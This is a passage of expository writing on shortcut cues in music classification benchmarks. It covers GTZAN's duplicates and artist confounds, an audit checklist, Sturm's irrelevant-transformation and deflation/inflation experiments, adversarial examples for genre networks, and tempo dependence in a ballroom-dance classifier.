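Transformers are the kind of network behind most current language models, while LSTMs and TCNs are older designs. MIDI-GPT's advantage also grew with training, from 4.4% after 5,000 steps to 14.4% after 10,000 and 30.2% after 20,000. Developers who compared these models on contaminated data would therefore partly be measuring how much each one benefits from the contamination. Bai and colleagues chose versions very similar to the test pieces, so the effect of a typical cover version is probably smaller.

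### How researchers use GTZAN now

Twelve years after the final version of the audit, researchers still publish GTZAN scores without correcting for the dataset's faults. In *ResMamba* (November 2026), Zhang and Qu reported 88.99% accuracy for a new kind of neural network, compared with 88.64% for the best earlier method in their table. They divided 999 readable excerpts at random into five parts and tested on each part in turn, after training on the other four.

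They kept each excerpt within a single part and concluded that "no audio content is shared between training and test sets". This is incorrect because GTZAN contains exact repetitions, which they did not remove. Each part has about a fifth of the excerpts with each label, so if a test excerpt has a copy under the same label, there is roughly a four in five chance that the copy is in the training data.

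They did not use an artist filter either. Their network got 93 of the 100 blues excerpts right, one of its best results. It may have learned to recognise blues, but recognising nine artists would produce the same result. Artist filtering changed the scores of Sturm's systems by 7 to 25 points, so a lead of 0.35 points over another method also means little.

Zhang and Qu provide better evidence on another dataset, FMA-Medium, whose official partition keeps any artist from appearing in both the training and test data. Their network scored 65.75%, compared with 62.99% for a standard image-recognition network trained in the same way, so its advantage over that network does not depend entirely on repeated artists. They also mention a 2025 study that removed near-duplicates from GTZAN, applied an artist filter and reported 82.4%. They left that study out of their main comparison because it used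 a different partition, so their table contains none of the GTZAN results obtained with an artist filter.

Other recent studies use GTZAN in a variety of ways:

- Rai and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained General-Purpose Audio Representations for Music Genre Classification*, report an accuracy of 81.5% using features from a network that had already learned from other audio.
- *Music Genre Classification* (2026) uses the 80–90% that systems typically score on GTZAN as a yardstick for a classifier of Nepali music.
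- *Latent Fourier Transform* (2026) uses the dataset for an experiment that requires "high-quality genre labels".
- *RAG-Audio* (2026) describes an attempt to reconstruct music from the brain scans of people who had listened to GTZAN excerpts.
- *Frequency-Aware Self-Supervised Music Representation Learning* (2026) includes GTZAN in tests of both genre classification and beat tracking.

The faults matter more for some of these uses than for others. A wrong genre label does not affect a test of beat tracking, for example, but a repeated recording might.

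Researchers who want to keep using GTZAN for genre are better off with a "fault-filtered" partition, which leaves out 70 of the original 1,000 excerpts. It has 443 excerpts for training, 197 for validation (choosing settings during development) and 290 for testing. Hugging Face's *GTZAN Music Genre Classification* page credits the partition to *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen, 2015). Sturm never wanted the field to abandon GTZAN, since a newer dataset may have the same faults without anyone having documented them.

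### Soundscapes and silence

Audits of other audio datasets have found cues unrelated to repeated artists. For recordings of city environments, an influential 2007 study had reported very good results with the "bag-of-frames" method, which cuts a recording into short slices, describes the sound of each slice and ignores their order. Lagrange, Lafay and colleagues tested the method on several new datasets in *The Bag-of-Frames Approach* (2015) and concluded that the original success probably came from a dataset whose recordings were unusually similar within each class. On more realistic data, the method was not significantly better than averaging the features over the whole recording.

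A dataset with no exact copies can still mislead people if its recordings vary too little. If all the recordings labelled "market" came from similar visits to a few markets, a system could match the label by recognising the conditions of those visits. Similarly, a system could match GTZAN's blues label by recognising nine artists.

The second case concerns software that distinguishes real speech from computer-generated speech. In *Speech is Silent, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) examined the data from ASVspoof, a series of competitions for such software. Real recordings tended to have longer silences at the beginning and end than fake ones. A classifier given only the length of the opening silence was correct up to 85% of the time.

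They also trained established detectors on recordings without these silences. The equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where a detector misses fakes as often as it rejects real speech, rose from 3% to 15%. This suggests that the detectors had relied partly on the silences. Silence is a poor security cue because a fraudster could add a second of it to a fake recording.

### An ordered checklist for an audit

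The order matters because the later steps depend on information from the earlier ones.

1. **Identify every item.** Record where it came from, including the artist, album, recording session, equipment and date where possible.
2. **Find exact copies.** Use fingerprints and confirm the matches by listening. Comparing files is not enough: *ArtifactBench* (2026), which describes a test for detectors of AI-generated music, notes that re-encoding or trimming a recording changes the file's digital signature.
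3. **Find looser links.** Look for other passages from the same recording, cover versions, remixes and samples. *Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification* (2026) reports that ignoring such links when dividing the data caused severe leakage between the training and test parts.
4. **Count the sources behind each label.** A label with 100 examples from nine artists has much less variety than its size suggests.
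5. **Check the labels against an independent description.** Estimate what a system that solved the intended problem would score, and investigate any result above that.
6. **Listen to the data, or look at it.** Note distortion and anything else that is more common under one label. This cannot reveal everything, since GTZAN also contains inaudible sound that a system can use.
7. **Try to predict the labels from simple properties.** Train a classifier on duration, silence, loudness or the source alone. In BALLROOM, tempo alone was enough to match most of the labels.
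8. **Divide the data again, keeping linked items together.** The links can form chains. *Measuring Cross-Cultural Style Diffusion Through Era Classification* (2026) describes a partition that connects artists who share a chart entry and assigns each connected group to a single part. A group can become too large for this, and the creators of the sample-identification dataset had to cut links in theirs and accept some risk of leakage.
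9. **Retrain and retest every system in the comparison.** Report the results for both the old and the new partitions, because correcting one system's score by another system's loss would repeat the mistake of assuming that the flaw affects them equally.
10. **Test on data from another source.** Choose a source with more variety within each label, and repeat the first seven steps on it to check that it does not share the same cues.

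## Changing what should not matter

An audit shows which cues a dataset contains, but not whether a particular system uses them. To find out, an experimenter can change the recordings in a way that should not affect the right answers, and see whether the system's answers change. Such a change, like filtering the hum out of the radio archive's flamenco tapes, is called an *irrelevant transformation*.

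Whether a change is irrelevant depends on the intended problem. Turning down the treble doesn't affect whether someone is singing, but it could affect whether a recording counts as "lo-fi". Slowing down a waltz changes its tempo but not its rhythm.

Few researchers had run such tests when *Classification Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Sturm, 2013) summarised more than 400 publications on genre recognition. Researchers compared a system's answers with the labels in 92% of them. Only 3% included a test in which researchers altered the music while keeping its genre recognisable to a person.

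### Three experiments on two genre classifiers

In *Two Systems for Automatic Music Genre Recognition*, Sturm (2012) rebuilt two leading systems and examined how they behaved on GTZAN. AdaBFFs, which adds up the votes of thousands of very simple rules, was 78% accurate. SRCAM, which approximates a new recording by combining a few training examples and chooses the label whose examples fit best, was 82% accurate.

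In the first experiment, Sturm trained and tested each system ten times, dividing the data differently each time, and looked for excerpts that got the same wrong label all ten times. Among the 100 disco excerpts, AdaBFFs made 10 of these persistent errors and SRCAM made 12. The two systems shared three of them, and Sturm considered all three forgivable. One, for example, contains only Barbra Streisand and Donna Summer singing slowly over piano and strings, without the drums and bass of the rest of the song. Others were harder to excuse:

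| Recording | GTZAN label | Label in all ten trials | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA, "Dancing Queen" | Disco | Rock | AdaBFFs |
| "Kung Fu Fighting" | Disco | Hip hop | SRCAM |
| "Funkytown" | Disco | Reggae | SRCAM |
| Bronski Beat, "Why?" | Disco | Classical | SRCAM |
| The Beach Boys, "Good Vibrations" | Rock | Disco | AdaBFFs |
| The Rolling Stones, "Honky Tonk Woman" | Rock | Disco | Both |

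Sturm argued that a system that understands disco should not be certain that "Kung Fu Fighting" belongs to another genre. SRCAM's errors suggest that it lacks this understanding, but their persistence is less remarkable than it seems. SRCAM trained on nine tenths of the dataset each time, so any two of its training sets shared about 90% of their excerpts, and its answers had little opportunity to change. A system can also make some bizarre mistakes and still get most of its other answers for good reasons.

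The second experiment used an irrelevant transformation. Sturm took 30 seconds of "Big Balls in Cowtown", a Western swing song by Bob Wills and the Texas Playboys that both systems labelled country. He split the sound into 94 frequency bands plus the lowest bass, switched some of the bands off, and ran the systems on the result. By varying which bands were off, he got AdaBFFs to apply all ten GTZAN labels to the song and SRCAM to apply eight. Some filters that left most of the bands on still led AdaBFFs to label the song disco, pop, reggae or rock.

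People recognise genres equally well on AM and FM radio, which filter music differently, so Sturm argued that a system able to recognise genre should tolerate such changes too. He judged by ear that the differences were often minor, but did not report a test with other listeners. The result did not surprise him, since both systems depend heavily on how energy is spread across frequencies, but he was puzzled that systems this sensitive had scored so well.

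Sturm's third experiment tested what music the systems would classify as most typical of each genre. He combined four loops at random from the 1,198 that came with Apple's GarageBand software, and kept a combination only if a system assigned it to a genre with extremely high confidence. For AdaBFFs, the threshold was a probability above 99.9% for one label. About one random combination in five passed. *How music listening programmes can be easily fooled* (Sturm, 2015) compares the system to a professor who marks the random compositions of naive students. The publication reporting this experiment was one of only two in Sturm's later survey that had systems compose music and then examined how representative it was.

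He chose one composition per genre from each system, 20 in all, and asked people to pick each one's genre from the list of ten. To take part, they first had to identify the genres of ten real GTZAN excerpts without a mistake, and 20 people did. On average they got 1.85 of the 20 compositions right, where random guessing would give 2, and the best participant got 4. Most people heard SRCAM's "reggae" as country, because it contained a loud banjo, and AdaBFFs's "rock" as jazz, because of its walking acoustic bass.

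Sturm anticipated the objection that these collages are not real music and differ from anything in the training data. He replied that a horse might give the right sum for every pair of digits, so testing more pairs would reveal little about its understanding, and it would be better to ask which sums make 5. The experiment does show that these systems can be extremely confident about a genre even when the music lacks the features people associate with it. But a system that must choose one of ten labels has no way to reject a meaningless collage, and it could fail on collages and still use something relevant when it labels real disco.

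### Deflation and inflation

In 2014 Sturm developed the filtering experiment into the general method that gave the "horse" its name. The aim was to explain a score by finding out whether it came from characteristics confounded with the labels, and Sturm described the method as a "sanity test". It has two parts, which a later article calls deflation and inflation:

1. Choose a kind of change that would not alter a listener's answer, and check that the system's score on the original recordings is better than chance.
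2. To *deflate* the score, take the recordings that the system labels correctly and apply a randomly chosen change to them. Keep the altered version of any recording that the system now gets wrong. For the others, go back to the original and try a different change. Repeat until the score is no better than chance.
3. To *inflate* the score, do the same with the recordings that the system labels incorrectly, and keep the altered versions that it gets right. Repeat until the score is nearly perfect.

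If both parts succeed, the score has moved from one extreme to the other while the system and the musical content stayed the same.

Sturm tried the method on three systems, changing the recordings with slight random filtering. According to Kereliuk and colleagues, in the first of two experiments he raised the systems' scores on three music datasets to perfect or lowered them to the level of random guessing. In the second, he found filters that made each system apply every one of its labels to the same ten recordings, most of which have horses in their titles, such as "Wild Horses" by the Rolling Stones. Sturm concluded that the systems had achieved excellent scores "in spite of not using musical knowledge".

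The same year, *On Evaluation Validity in Music Autotagging* (Gouyon, Sturm and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to the simpler question of whether a recording contains singing. The researchers chose this question because people agree on the answer, whereas listeners often disagree about genre. They took recordings from three public datasets, corrected the labels by listening, and used an artist filter. The last two steps removed two of the faults that complicate results on GTZAN.

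Gouyon and colleagues trained and tested three methods, including SRCAM, on eight divisions of the data, which gave 24 systems. Their filters split the sound into 96 bands and turned down a random selection of them by up to 20 decibels, to as little as a hundredth of their original power.

Comparing the deflated scores with chance took some care, because singing is much more common than its absence. In one dataset, CAL500, 444 of the 502 recordings contain singing, so a program that always answered "vocals" would be right 88% of the time. Gouyon and colleagues therefore considered every program that ignores the audio and answers "vocals" with some fixed probability p. If a system gets x of the vocal recordings and y of the others right, they calculated

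max over p of P(X ≥ x) × P(Y ≥ y)

where X and Y are the numbers that such a program would get right in each group. This is the best chance that any guessing program has of doing at least as well as the system on both groups. If it was above 1%, they treated the system's result as consistent with guessing.

Deflation brought the systems down to this level, and inflation raised their average F-scores to between 0.89 and 1. On CAL500, for example, one method's average rose from 0.70 to 1.

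The researchers then did the same for rankings. They left unchanged the recordings that system A labelled correctly and system B did not, and filtered the rest until A was significantly better. Then they started again and made B significantly better. They succeeded in all 48 comparisons. Their significance test counts only the recordings on which exactly one system is right. If there are 20 of these, one system must be right on at least 16 for the difference to be significant at the 1% level.

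Gouyon and colleagues also checked that the filters were irrelevant to human listeners. They played 32 clips, half of them filtered versions of the other half, to 152 people and asked whether each clip contained singing. Participants were right 98% of the time, and the filters made no significant difference.

The researchers also checked whether the filtered recordings were simply unlike the training data. They trained simple classifiers to tell short slices of the training data from short slices of the test data. If filtering had made the test data unusual, this task should have become easier. The measured difference was generally about the same with and without filtering, although on one dataset it rose from about 0.25 to 0.39 after deflation. The classifiers were weak, so they could have missed subtler changes.

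Gouyon and colleagues wanted to find out whether the original score was a valid measure of ability. They concluded that it was not, and that the systems had probably learned an unidentified confound. They distinguish their method from ordinary robustness testing, in which researchers make conditions progressively harder and expect scores to fall.

### What a search can produce by itself

Deflation and inflation are both searches, and a search can succeed even if the system is not a horse. Suppose that a system recognises singing well, but that each filter has a 5% chance of causing an error on any given recording, independently of the other filters. This system withstands 95% of filters. But the chance that at least one filter out of 30 fools it on a particular recording is

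1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

so a patient experimenter could make it fail on 79% of the recordings it had labelled correctly. The result depends as much on the number of tries as on the system:

| Chance that one filter causes an error | Fooled within 5 tries | Within 10 tries | Within 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99.9% |

Inflation can succeed just as easily, because it keeps the right answers and throws away the wrong ones, so even random guessing would end up with a nearly perfect score. A program that guesses at random among ten labels has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of being right at least once in 30 tries. With two labels, as in the singing experiment, the chance is 99.9% after ten tries. A program guessing at random among ten labels would also need only about 29 filtered versions of a song, on average, to produce all ten labels.

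Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If every filter changes the system's answer on the same borderline 5% of recordings, and no filter affects the rest, then 30 tries will fool the system on only 5% of recordings. An experimenter who reports only the final score has not shown whether the errors are independent or overlap in this way. Reporting how many answers change after each try would help to distinguish the two cases.

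The 2014 results are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear. Gouyon and colleagues plotted ten rounds of deflation for systems that started at about 85%. If each round made such a system mislabel 5% of the recordings it still labelled correctly, it would end at about 51%. A system can therefore fall to chance in ten rounds even if most filters do not make it err. The comparison with guessing programs does not correct for this, because it ignores that the experimenters chose the filters by looking at the system's answers. The reversed rankings have the same weakness. If two equally good systems made different mistakes, an experimenter could put either one ahead by keeping the results in which it did better and trying again on the rest.

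The experiments do rule out one flattering explanation of the scores. A system that responded only to the presence of a voice would have given the same answer however many filters the experimenters tried. Between that ideal and a horse there is a wide range of systems that use some relevant information and make errors when the sound changes. To place a system within that range, an experiment needs further controls:

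- **Measure the effect of a single change.** Choose the filters before seeing any of the system's answers, apply one to each recording, and report how many answers change in each direction. This number does not grow with the experimenter's patience.
- **Give the same number of tries to something else.** Run the search on a random guesser and on a system whose cue is known. Even human listeners would look worse after a search. If they slipped on 2% of clips at random, they would make at least one mistake in ten tries on 18% of clips.
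- **Include changes that should matter.** Remove the voice from a song, or add one to an instrumental piece. A system that ignores these changes but responds to slight filtering is much more likely to be a horse than one that responds to both.
- **Test listeners on the versions that fooled the system.** A search may pick out the few filters that do noticeable damage, so a test on typical filters could miss it. Gouyon and colleagues used clips representative of those in their experiments, which is the right approach.
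- **Confirm the result on new recordings.** If a filter turned country songs into "disco" during the search, apply the same filter to country songs that played no part in it.

### Changing every recording in the same way

Qin and Lerch, in *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, skipped the search because they already suspected that a genre classifier might be using the exact pitch to which musicians had tuned their instruments. The international standard sets the note A above middle C at 440 hertz. Actual tuning varies with the type of instrument, the musicians' taste and even room temperature, and it can differ from the standard by a quarter-tone (half the smallest step on a piano) or more. Listeners would assign a song to the same genre even if the whole band had tuned slightly high.

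Qin and Lerch adapted a neural network to two datasets, GTZAN and FMA-small, which has 8,000 clips in eight genres. They then shifted the pitch of all the test recordings by the same amount, without changing the tempo, and measured the accuracy. They repeated this for shifts of up to five semitones up or down, in steps of a fraction of a semitone.

Accuracy was highest with no shift, at 88.0% on GTZAN and 61.9% on FMA-small, and tended to fall as the shift grew. The researchers had expected this decline, because large shifts make instruments sound unnatural. But accuracy also peaked at or near every whole semitone and dipped in between, with swings of up to about 10%.

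This pattern is better evidence than a drop in accuracy alone would have been, because the whole-semitone shifts serve as a control for the processing itself. A shift of a whole semitone moves every note onto another standard note, while a shift of half a semitone puts them all between standard notes. If distortion from the pitch-shifting software had caused the errors, a whole semitone should have done at least as much damage as half a semitone, but it did less. Qin and Lerch also reviewed the software's code with its developers to make sure that it did not favour particular shifts.

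The effect was strong for pop and almost absent for jazz. Qin and Lerch suggest that synthesisers normally default to 440 hertz, while musicians tune acoustic instruments themselves, so the training data for acoustic genres covers more tunings. The effect may also have arisen because tuning helped the network to recognise albums. They divided the recordings at random, so excerpts from the same album could appear in both the training and test data.

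The experiment shows that the network used tuning, but not that tuning was its main cue. Its accuracy remained far above chance even where it dipped. On this evidence, it is more accurate to call the network partly a horse than to give a yes or no.

Qin and Lerch then retrained the network on recordings shifted by the same small steps, and the pattern disappeared. Developers often add pitch-shifted copies to their training data, but they usually shift them by whole semitones. These copies keep the tuning of the originals, so they would not teach a network to ignore tuning.

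### How adversarial examples differ

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a system give a particular wrong answer. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to see could fool image classifiers. These alterations look like irrelevant transformations, but they are produced by a different procedure and support different conclusions. *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information Research* (Sturm and Flexer, 2023) nevertheless counts attacks of this kind as irrelevant transformations.

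Sturm's filters are random, and an experimenter can try them without knowing how the system works. The adversary that Kereliuk and colleagues built for music uses the network's parameters. It starts with a recording and a target label, and calculates how a small change in each input value would affect the network's confidence in that label. It then changes all the values slightly to raise that confidence, and repeats the process up to 100 times. The network receives overlapping slices of audio, whose values cannot vary freely, so after each step the adversary corrects the result to match a possible sound. It also moves the result back towards the original if the total change exceeds a set limit.

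Kereliuk and colleagues tried this on two kinds of network. One processes a single slice of about 46 milliseconds at a time, and the other, a convolutional network, detects patterns across more than two seconds. They trained both on the Latin Music Database, which has 3,229 tracks in ten genres, using an artist filter. They then used the adversary to try to make every answer wrong. They also trained a second version of each network on adversarial examples to see whether this would protect it.

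| Network | Normalised accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Music relative to distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-slice | 63% | 3% | 37.8 dB |
| Single-slice, trained on adversarial examples | 55% | 6% | 36.5 dB |
| Convolutional | 63% | 21% | 9.6 dB |
| Convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 56% | 21% | 9.7 dB |

The last column compares the power of the music with that of the added distortion, so a higher number means a smaller change. At 37.8 decibels, the music is about 6,000 times as powerful as the distortion. At 9.6 decibels, it is only about nine times as powerful, so the change is hard to call slight. The convolutional network was therefore much harder to fool. The extra training lowered accuracy on ordinary recordings and gave almost no protection. Kereliuk and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible adversarial examples for training on a small sample to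 help.

In another experiment, Kereliuk and colleagues used the ten recordings from Sturm's 2014 test and a single-slice network trained on GTZAN. The adversary tried to make this network apply each of the ten labels to each recording with high confidence, and succeeded in all but one case. The distortion was audible, unlike that in the image studies, but they describe it as very minor and say it left the melody, rhythm, lyrics and instruments unchanged.

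None of this is enough to show that a network is a horse. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues have offered an explanation of adversarial examples that does not depend on confounds at all. Consider a system that adds up its inputs after multiplying each by a weight:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If an adversary changes every input by a tiny amount ε, in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by

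ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

This sum grows with the number of inputs. The convolutional network receives 51,300 values at a time (513 frequencies in 100 slices), so changes that are individually negligible can add up and alter its answer. This could happen even if all the large weights were on musically relevant properties.

Pfungst made Hans tap 14 times for the sum of 3 and 4 by using a movement that ordinary questioners also made, and made at the right moment, so his experiment explained how the horse had been getting its answers. An adversary adds a pattern tailored to one recording and one network. That pattern may never occur in an ordinary recording, in which case it cannot explain the system's score. To show that the system is a horse, an experimenter would have to find a cue that varies with the labels in the original data, and show that the system does worse without it. Whether a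 pattern that predicts the labels but is this easily disrupted counts as a real feature of the music is a separate dispute.

Kereliuk and colleagues say they have "no idea" whether their networks for Latin music use irrelevant characteristics, although they consider such sensitivity a bad sign for how well the networks would handle new music. Their altered recordings differed from the originals mainly at high frequencies, which implies that small amounts of energy there strongly affect the answers. An experimenter could follow this up by removing the high frequencies from all the test recordings and measuring how far the score falls.

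## Tracing a score to its cause: a ballroom-dance classifier

Showing that an altered recording changes a system's answer is easier than finding out what the answer depends on. In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm tried to find out why a neural network labelled 190 of 206 BALLROOM test recordings correctly. He worked out what information it could use, then ran five experiments on it.

The design came from Aggelos Pikrakis, a computer scientist at the University of Piraeus. Systems built with it had the highest accuracy, 77.6%, in a 2013 contest for classifying Latin music. The contest's dataset was not public, so Sturm trained a network of this design on BALLROOM, with the two kinds of waltz merged into one label. The network's normalised accuracy was 91.4%. In *Revisiting Priorities*, Sturm puts the probability of doing as well by random guessing below 10⁻¹³⁸. His tempo-only classifier reached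 93.6% with the halved and doubled tempos.

Pikrakis (2013), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Rhythm Modelling with Applications*, called the network's inputs "rhythmic signatures". In his own test on ballroom music, one version of the network mislabelled about 12% of these signatures, excluding low-confidence cases. He took such results as evidence that networks can use the signatures to tell genres apart. Sturm could therefore test the hypothesis that the network labels dances by recognising their rhythmic patterns.

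### What the network receives

The method describes how a recording repeats over time:

1. Cut the recording into overlapping 10-second segments, with a new one starting every second.
2. Cut each segment into frames of a tenth of a second, with a new one starting every 5 milliseconds.
3. Describe each frame with 13 numbers that summarise how its energy is spread between 110 hertz and 4.43 kilohertz.
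4. Compare the sequence of frames with a copy of itself shifted by 5 milliseconds, and measure the average difference. Repeat for 10 milliseconds, 15 milliseconds and so on up to 4 seconds, which makes 800 shifts.
5. Convert the 800 differences into 800 values between 0 and 1. A value near 1 marks a sharp dip in the difference, which means that the sound repeats after that length of time.

If F(i) is the list of numbers for frame i, and a segment has N frames, the difference at a shift of k frames is

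D(k) = (1 / (N − k)) × Σ ‖F(i) − F(i − k)‖

where the sum covers every frame that has another one k frames before it, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between two lists. This is Pikrakis's formula. Sturm's version averages the distances slightly differently, but a dip has the same meaning.

One waltz in BALLROOM, for example, has a tempo of about 180 beats per minute, or three per second. Its 800 values peak about every 0.33 seconds, which is one beat, and the highest peaks are about a second apart, or one bar.

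The network passes these values through six layers of units. The first four layers have 500 units each, the fifth has 2,000, and the last has seven, one for each label. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds the products, and the last layer turns the results into a probability for each label. The recording then gets the label that is most probable in the largest number of its segments. The network has about 2.2 million adjustable numbers, too many for anyone to work out its rules by reading them.

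### What dissection rules out

The first few steps discard much of what a listener would notice. The 13 numbers cannot represent detail in the spectrum finer than about 11 semitones, which is almost an octave. The network therefore cannot be using melodies or chords, which depend on much smaller intervals.

Step 4 removes most of the information about instruments, because it records how much two moments differ but not how they differ. A change from piano to trumpet could produce the same number as a change from a drum to silence. The network therefore cannot recognise a tango by the sound of the bandoneon, although that would work well on this dataset. Sturm's analysis supports the claim that the features are insensitive to instruments "to a large extent", which is slightly weaker than his conclusion that the network cannot be using them at all. A drum's sharp attack might still leave a narrower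 dip than bowed strings do.

He also switched off the 250 first-layer units with the smallest weights, and the results did not change. They also did not change when he smoothed the 800 values to remove ripples faster than about ten per second, so the cue does not depend on the finest detail of the curve.

Only timing within a 10-second window remains. That includes tempo, metre and rhythmic patterns, as well as statistics with no musical name. Sturm argues that a pattern must occur at least twice within 4 seconds to show up in the features. A one-bar pattern with four beats would then need a tempo above 120 beats per minute, and all official rumba tempos are slower. But Pikrakis chose the 4-second limit so that one bar of slow music would fit, and a single dip at the length of one bar already records a repetition. Dissection therefore does not rule out that the network recognises rhythm.

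### Pitch shifting and time stretching

In the first experiment, Sturm tested whether the cue was timing. He used deflation and inflation, but increased the change in steps of 1% instead of trying random filters. He first changed the pitch alone, then the speed alone.

Pitch shifts of up to 16%, about two and a half semitones, had little effect. Changing the duration by at most 6% could lower normalised accuracy to 14.3%, the level of random guessing, or raise it to 100%. A 5% change makes a 30-second excerpt 1.5 seconds longer or shorter. The network had an F-score of 0.81 for rumba at the original speed, but changes of at most 3% could make it miss the rumba recordings.

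The direction of the changes also points to tempo. The 16 recordings that the network had got wrong mostly moved towards their dance's typical tempo before the network got them right, while the 190 others moved away from it. When twelve cha cha excerpts were sped up by an average of 3.7 beats per minute, the network called most of them tangos. In his shorter account, Sturm says this happened to all the cha cha recordings.

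This experiment is more convincing than the random filtering of 2014, because the number of versions tried cannot explain the result. The speed search needed at most 12 versions of each recording, six faster and six slower, whereas the pitch search used up to 32 and barely changed the score. Both searches used the same software, so damage to the audio from processing is also an unlikely explanation.

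The result rules out that the network recognises rhythmic patterns regardless of speed. It does not show that the network measures tempo, because its inputs record time in seconds rather than beats. A pattern that repeats after 2 seconds produces a peak at position 400 of the 800 values, and making the music 5% slower moves that peak to position 420. A network that had learned exactly where the peaks of a real cha cha rhythm fall could therefore also fail this test.

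### Noise bursts

Sturm's tempo-only classifier had confused dances with similar tempos until he halved or doubled some of those tempos. The network did not confuse those dances. His next hypothesis was that the network also used tempo, and that some further cue had the effect of halving or doubling it.

To test this, he made 200 recordings, each containing only a 68-millisecond burst of noise, repeated at a steady rate, and very faint background noise. The rates ranged from 50 to 260 bursts per minute. The bursts within each recording were equally loud, so there were no accents or bars, and no rhythm beyond a regular pulse.

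The network confidently assigned certain ranges of rates to each dance. For jive, quickstep and tango, the ranges overlapped with the tempos of the training recordings, and with half and double those tempos. The ranges overlapped only with half the training tempos for samba, and only with double the training tempos for cha cha and rumba. Sturm had applied the same factors to these three dances in the tempo-only classifier.

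The experiment shows that the network doesn't need a dance's rhythmic pattern to choose that dance's label with confidence. It resembles Pfungst's experiment of bending forward to make Hans tap, because in both the suspected cue produced answers when there was no problem to solve. The comparison is imperfect because noise bursts are very unlike the training data, and the network had to choose one of seven labels for each. But the unfamiliar input alone would not explain why its choices matched the dances' tempos.

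### Stress patterns

A steady pulse has no metre, so the network might behave differently if the bursts formed bars. In particular, it might use groups of three to recognise a waltz. In the third experiment, Sturm stressed every second, third or fourth burst, either by giving it four times the amplitude of the others or by removing the low frequencies from the others. He used 200 rates for each combination of grouping and method, making 1,200 recordings.

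Most answers depended on the rate and stayed the same whatever the stress pattern. The most common set of answers, at 24 of the 200 rates, was "cha cha" for all three groupings. Adding stresses to the plain pulse changed the network's answer to "waltz" at some rates near 80 to 90 per minute, a typical waltz tempo. But stressing every third burst did not strongly favor "waltz".

This makes simple metre an unlikely explanation of the score. It is weaker evidence about the accents and syncopation of real dance music, which involve several instruments and are much more complex than a pattern in which every third burst is louder.

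### Forced changes of tempo

The first three experiments led Sturm to predict that he could get any label for any recording by choosing the right tempo. Any recording at 130 beats per minute, for example, should be labeled a tango. He began by stretching and compressing all the test recordings by various amounts and counting how many different labels each received. Half of the recordings got three different labels with changes of up to 8% either way, and 90% got between three and seven with changes of up to 15%.

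He also collected the network's answers at 32 speeds within that 15% range, for a total of 6,592 altered recordings. The network labelled about 47% of the cha cha versions and 66% of the waltz versions correctly, and called more than 20% of the rumba versions waltzes. He counted every version instead of stopping when an answer changed, so these figures do not depend on a search for failures.

Finally, he looked for tempos at which all the recordings would get the same label. There were none, so his prediction failed in its strongest form. He did find six narrow ranges in which every test recording of two or three dances got the same one:

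| New tempo (beats per minute) | Actual dances | Network's answer for all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 95–96.5 | Cha cha, rumba, tango | Rumba |
| 129–130.5 | Cha cha, jive, tango | Tango |
| 139.7–143.7 | Cha cha, rumba | Waltz |
| 144.5–147.5 | Cha cha, jive | Samba |
| 155.75–157 | Cha cha, tango | Waltz |
| 229–232 | Jive, quickstep | Cha cha |

The network could thus be made to label all 33 cha cha recordings in the test set as rumbas, tangos, waltzes or sambas, although their rhythmic patterns stayed the same. This is strong evidence against the claim that the network's high precision on cha cha came from recognising the dance's characteristic patterns.

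If tempo alone had determined the answer, all recordings at the same tempo would have received the same label. They did not, so the network must also have been using something else in the recordings.

### Random rhythms

In the last experiment, Sturm used the network to select from random rhythms, much as he had earlier used two genre classifiers to select from random collages of loops. If the network had learned the dances' rhythmic patterns, the rhythms it labelled most confidently should resemble them.

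He generated two-bar patterns for four percussion parts. Each beat had four positions, and each position had a one in four chance of containing a note, which was equally likely to be stressed or unstressed. A program then played each pattern repeatedly for 15 seconds, using recorded samples of real instruments.

He gave the network every advantage in the test for jive. The instruments were ones typical of jive (bass drum, snare, tom and hi-hat), each bar had four beats and began with a stressed bass drum, and the tempo was in the official range of 168 to 176 beats per minute. Of 6,020 recordings, 447 received a label with maximum confidence:

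| Label | Recordings |
|---|---|
| Jive | 128 |
| Waltz | 122 |
| Tango | 79 |
| The other four dances together | 118 |

Sturm picked four of these at random, one each from jive, quickstep, tango and waltz, and transcribed them. He had difficulty hearing any similarity to the dances in any of them, and got similar results when he repeated the experiment for the other labels. The clearest failure is the 122 recordings labelled as waltzes, which all had four beats to the bar, while a waltz has three.

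The experiment shows that the network can assign complete confidence to a dance label even when the music lacks that dance's basic metre. It is weaker evidence that the network cannot recognise a real jive pattern, because random notes may rarely produce one. Sturm was also the only judge in this experiment, whereas he had tested the collages on 20 listeners.

It also complicates the explanation based on tempo. All 6,020 recordings had nearly the same tempo, but the network confidently applied each of the seven labels to some of them, so the arrangement of the notes must have affected its answers. Different arrangements may have produced their strongest repetitions at different intervals, some of which matched the beat of another dance.

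### What caused the score

Sturm concludes that the score appears to come from "some cue highly related to the confounding of tempo with label". This is more cautious than saying that the network detects tempo. He never fully identified the cue, and in particular did not find out what made the network treat a samba as if it were half as fast, or a rumba as if it were twice as fast.

In *¿El Caballo Viejo?*, Sturm, Kereliuk and Larsen (2015) rebuilt the contest-winning system and tested it on the Latin Music Database, which seems to have a weaker link between tempo and label than BALLROOM. Tempo changes of at most 6% still greatly lowered or raised its score. They concluded that the system was using "low-level absolute time characteristics", meaning features of the sound tied to intervals in seconds. A system that is sensitive to small tempo changes may therefore be detecting only tempo, or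 it may have learned intervals for which musicians have no name.

Sturm claims more than the experiments show when he says that the network "is not recognising rhythmic patterns". They show that its score is not evidence of that ability and that it can ignore patterns a dancer would notice, but not that patterns contribute nothing. Sturm and Flexer are more cautious about the simpler classifiers they later tested on BALLROOM, and say that at best these rely on "at least tempo and rhythm".

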